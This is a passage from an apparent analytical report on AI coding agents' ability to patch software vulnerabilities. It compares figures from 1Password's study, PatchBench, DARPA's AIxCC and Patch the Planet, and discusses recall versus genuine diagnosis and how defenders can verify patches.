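The 86% is no better as an estimate of good repairs. According to Wheeler, even the rebuttal calls the figure far too generous, because blocking an exploit is not a full repair. The flaw in Spring AI, a Java framework, shows the difference. Attackers could pass input to an unsafe expression evaluator, and both models often tried to fix this by neutralizing certain characters in the input. That can block the supplied exploit but leave the evaluator open to other malicious inputs. A sound fix replaces the evaluator with a restricted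 one.

The 86% and the 26.0% can therefore both be accurate. They differ for much the same reason as the 97% and 59% in *PatchBench*, although the two sides in this dispute also counted different sets of patches.

The 26.0% figure has its own weaknesses. The two models under test also graded the patches, and 1Password averaged their grades. The results varied widely among the six flaws, so the average is a poor guide to any one of them and a worse guide to vulnerabilities in general. The grading may also have been too lenient, because more than a third of the patches that counted as fixing the flaw only blocked a route to the dangerous code, as in Spring AI.

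The study also has no human comparison. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a polemical blog post, points out that in both codebases where the paper describes human repairs, the first fix was defective. Two fixes are too few to estimate a human failure rate, but the objection is fair because a defender choosing between a model and an engineer needs to know how often each gets such a repair right.

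Several of the parties have an interest in the outcome. 1Password sells security software, and this was its new research team's first project. The paper uses two patches from a programme called Patch the Planet to illustrate the limits of AI patching. Trail of Bits runs that programme with OpenAI, according to its own *Introducing Patch the Planet*, so in its rebuttal it was defending its own work and its partner's model. Hussain, who also criticised the paper, used to work at Trail of Bits and notes that the paper's authors did too. 1Password has released all 6,480 patches, so outsiders can check much of the argument.

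### Flaws with no patch to recall

A model can't recall the developer's patch for a flaw that no developer has fixed. The US defence research agency DARPA tested systems on such flaws in its AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC). In the August 2025 final, seven autonomous systems had about 143 hours to find and repair flaws in open-source programs. The organizers planted 63 flaws, most of them written by hand but inspired by past bugs.

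The competition scores are a poor measure of how well the models repair flaws, because several systems broke down. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, whose authors include members of the winning team, therefore tested agents separately on the same flaws. One was Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose training data ends in October 2024. In three runs per flaw, it patched 53 of the 63 flaws with code that compiled, stopped the exploit and passed the project's tests. Experts judged 33 of these patches correct and 20 wrong.

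Recall of developer patches can't explain the 33. The paper attributes them largely to well-known fix patterns, such as a boundary check, a null check or safe settings for an XML parser. These patterns worked where the crash report pointed to the cause and the nearby code contained everything needed for the fix. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, agents often capped the number of repetitions instead of correcting the logic that kept the loop running.

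Team Atlanta, the winning team, later repeated the test with newer models. *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* describes ten combinations of agents and models from February 2026. The best repaired about 45 of the 63 flaws correctly and the weakest about 36. Depending on the combination, 20–40% of the patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong. The reviewers found 145 such patches, and the most common fault was a change to the program's normal behaviour. For example, several agents correctly added a null check but also added an early return that skipped later steps. A smaller group of patches used an unsuitable remedy. For a flaw based on the logging library Log4j, many agents restricted a dangerous lookup feature to certain protocols when the correct fix was to disable it.

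Memory can still help a model repair hand-written flaws. The organizers planted them in public programs, so a model that remembers the original code could repair some of them by restoring it. The 25 previously unknown flaws that the AIxCC systems found in real projects are better evidence in this respect, because they had no planted edit to undo. The systems patched 12 of them.

*The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a prototype that patched all 23 of the flaws it tried. Only 11 of these were in independent software, and a patch counted as successful if it stopped the proof of concept. Since the strongest agents stop nearly every proof of concept, this result is good evidence that the prototype can block a new exploit, but not that it can repair the cause.

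Results from Patch the Planet also show whether maintainers accepted the proposed changes. In the project's first week, in June 2026, engineers working with models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber opened 64 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 19 projects, and maintainers had merged 37 by the time the company reported its results. A maintainer's review can be harder to pass than a benchmark's tests. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, found that many AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench's tests would not be good enough to merge. It notes that the models had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback.

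A merged fix for a newly found bug can't be a recalled developer patch, but many of the 37 merged pull requests added tests, security scanning or new features rather than repairing vulnerabilities. Trail of Bits says its best contributions were arguably not bug or security fixes at all. Its engineers also directed the models and checked their findings, so the merges don't measure what a model can do alone. The maintainers of the web library aiohttp wrote all eight of its fixes themselves. The 37 merges out of 64 pull requests also aren't a success rate, because many of the others were still awaiting a decision.

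### What a defender can check

The stricter checks in these studies mostly depend on knowing the answer. *PatchBench* compares each patch with a correct repair, and Le and colleagues use tests that the maintainers published with their fix. A defender facing a new flaw has neither. The exploit and the project's existing tests are usually all there is, and a large share of the patches that pass such checks are wrong:

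| Study and system | Date | Checks passed | Patches still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIxCC *SoK*, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2026 (2025 model) | Exploit and existing tests | 38% |
| Team Atlanta, ten combinations | February 2026 | Exploit and existing tests | 20–40% |
| *PatchBench*, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | Exploit | 39% |
| Le and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 | October 2026 | Exploit | 33% |

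The studies used different flaws and different definitions of "wrong", so the last column can't show whether models are becoming more reliable. The repeated AIxCC test is a better guide because the flaws and the method stayed the same. In that test, correct repairs rose from 33 with a 2025 model to about 45 with the best models of February 2026. The newest models in the table are out of date, and Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra might do better.

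If a third of the patches that look finished are wrong, someone has to review all of them. The attempts in 1Password's study cost an average of about $2.50 each, or roughly $10 of computing for every clean fix. Reviewing the patches to find the clean one costs far more. Wheeler quotes the paper's argument that anyone who understands a complex flaw well enough to judge a patch could often have written a correct one.

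A defender can check a patch without a known answer by generating further attacks with a fuzzer, or by comparing the patched program's output on harmless inputs with the vulnerable version's. The comparison can't show whether a patch has changed behaviour that needed to change, as in mruby. Team Atlanta also had several agents patch the same flaw and another agent choose among the patches that passed the automatic checks. The chosen patches were usually at least as good as the best single agent's, and three candidates gave most of the benefit.

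### Mistaking recall for skill, and patterns for memorization

A team that mistakes recall for skill will overestimate how well a model can repair new flaws. In a hypothetical test, a model recalls the fixes for half the flaws and works out fixes for 60% of the rest. It scores 80%, but it would repair only 60% of new flaws, so a team that planned for one failure in five would face two in five. The team may also choose the wrong model, since one that remembers more old patches can outscore one that diagnoses better. The failures are likely to resemble the mruby case, where the published fix contains a diagnosis that the model can't make for itself.

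The opposite error is to dismiss a correct patch as memorized because thousands of programs contain one like it. A defender who does this will write parameterized queries and simple bounds checks by hand, even though these are the repairs models make most reliably. A tester who does this will leave these flaws out of the test, and the score will understate how much of a defender's ordinary work the model can do.

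In the AIxCC final, a large function in the network program shadowsocks-libev contained five planted overflows, all variations on the same mistake. Three systems patched overflows for which they had no triggering input. According to the AIxCC *SoK*, some of these systems had recognized the repeated mistake and fixed every instance at once. None of the five overflows had a developer patch that the systems could recall, and the fix was an ordinary bounds check.
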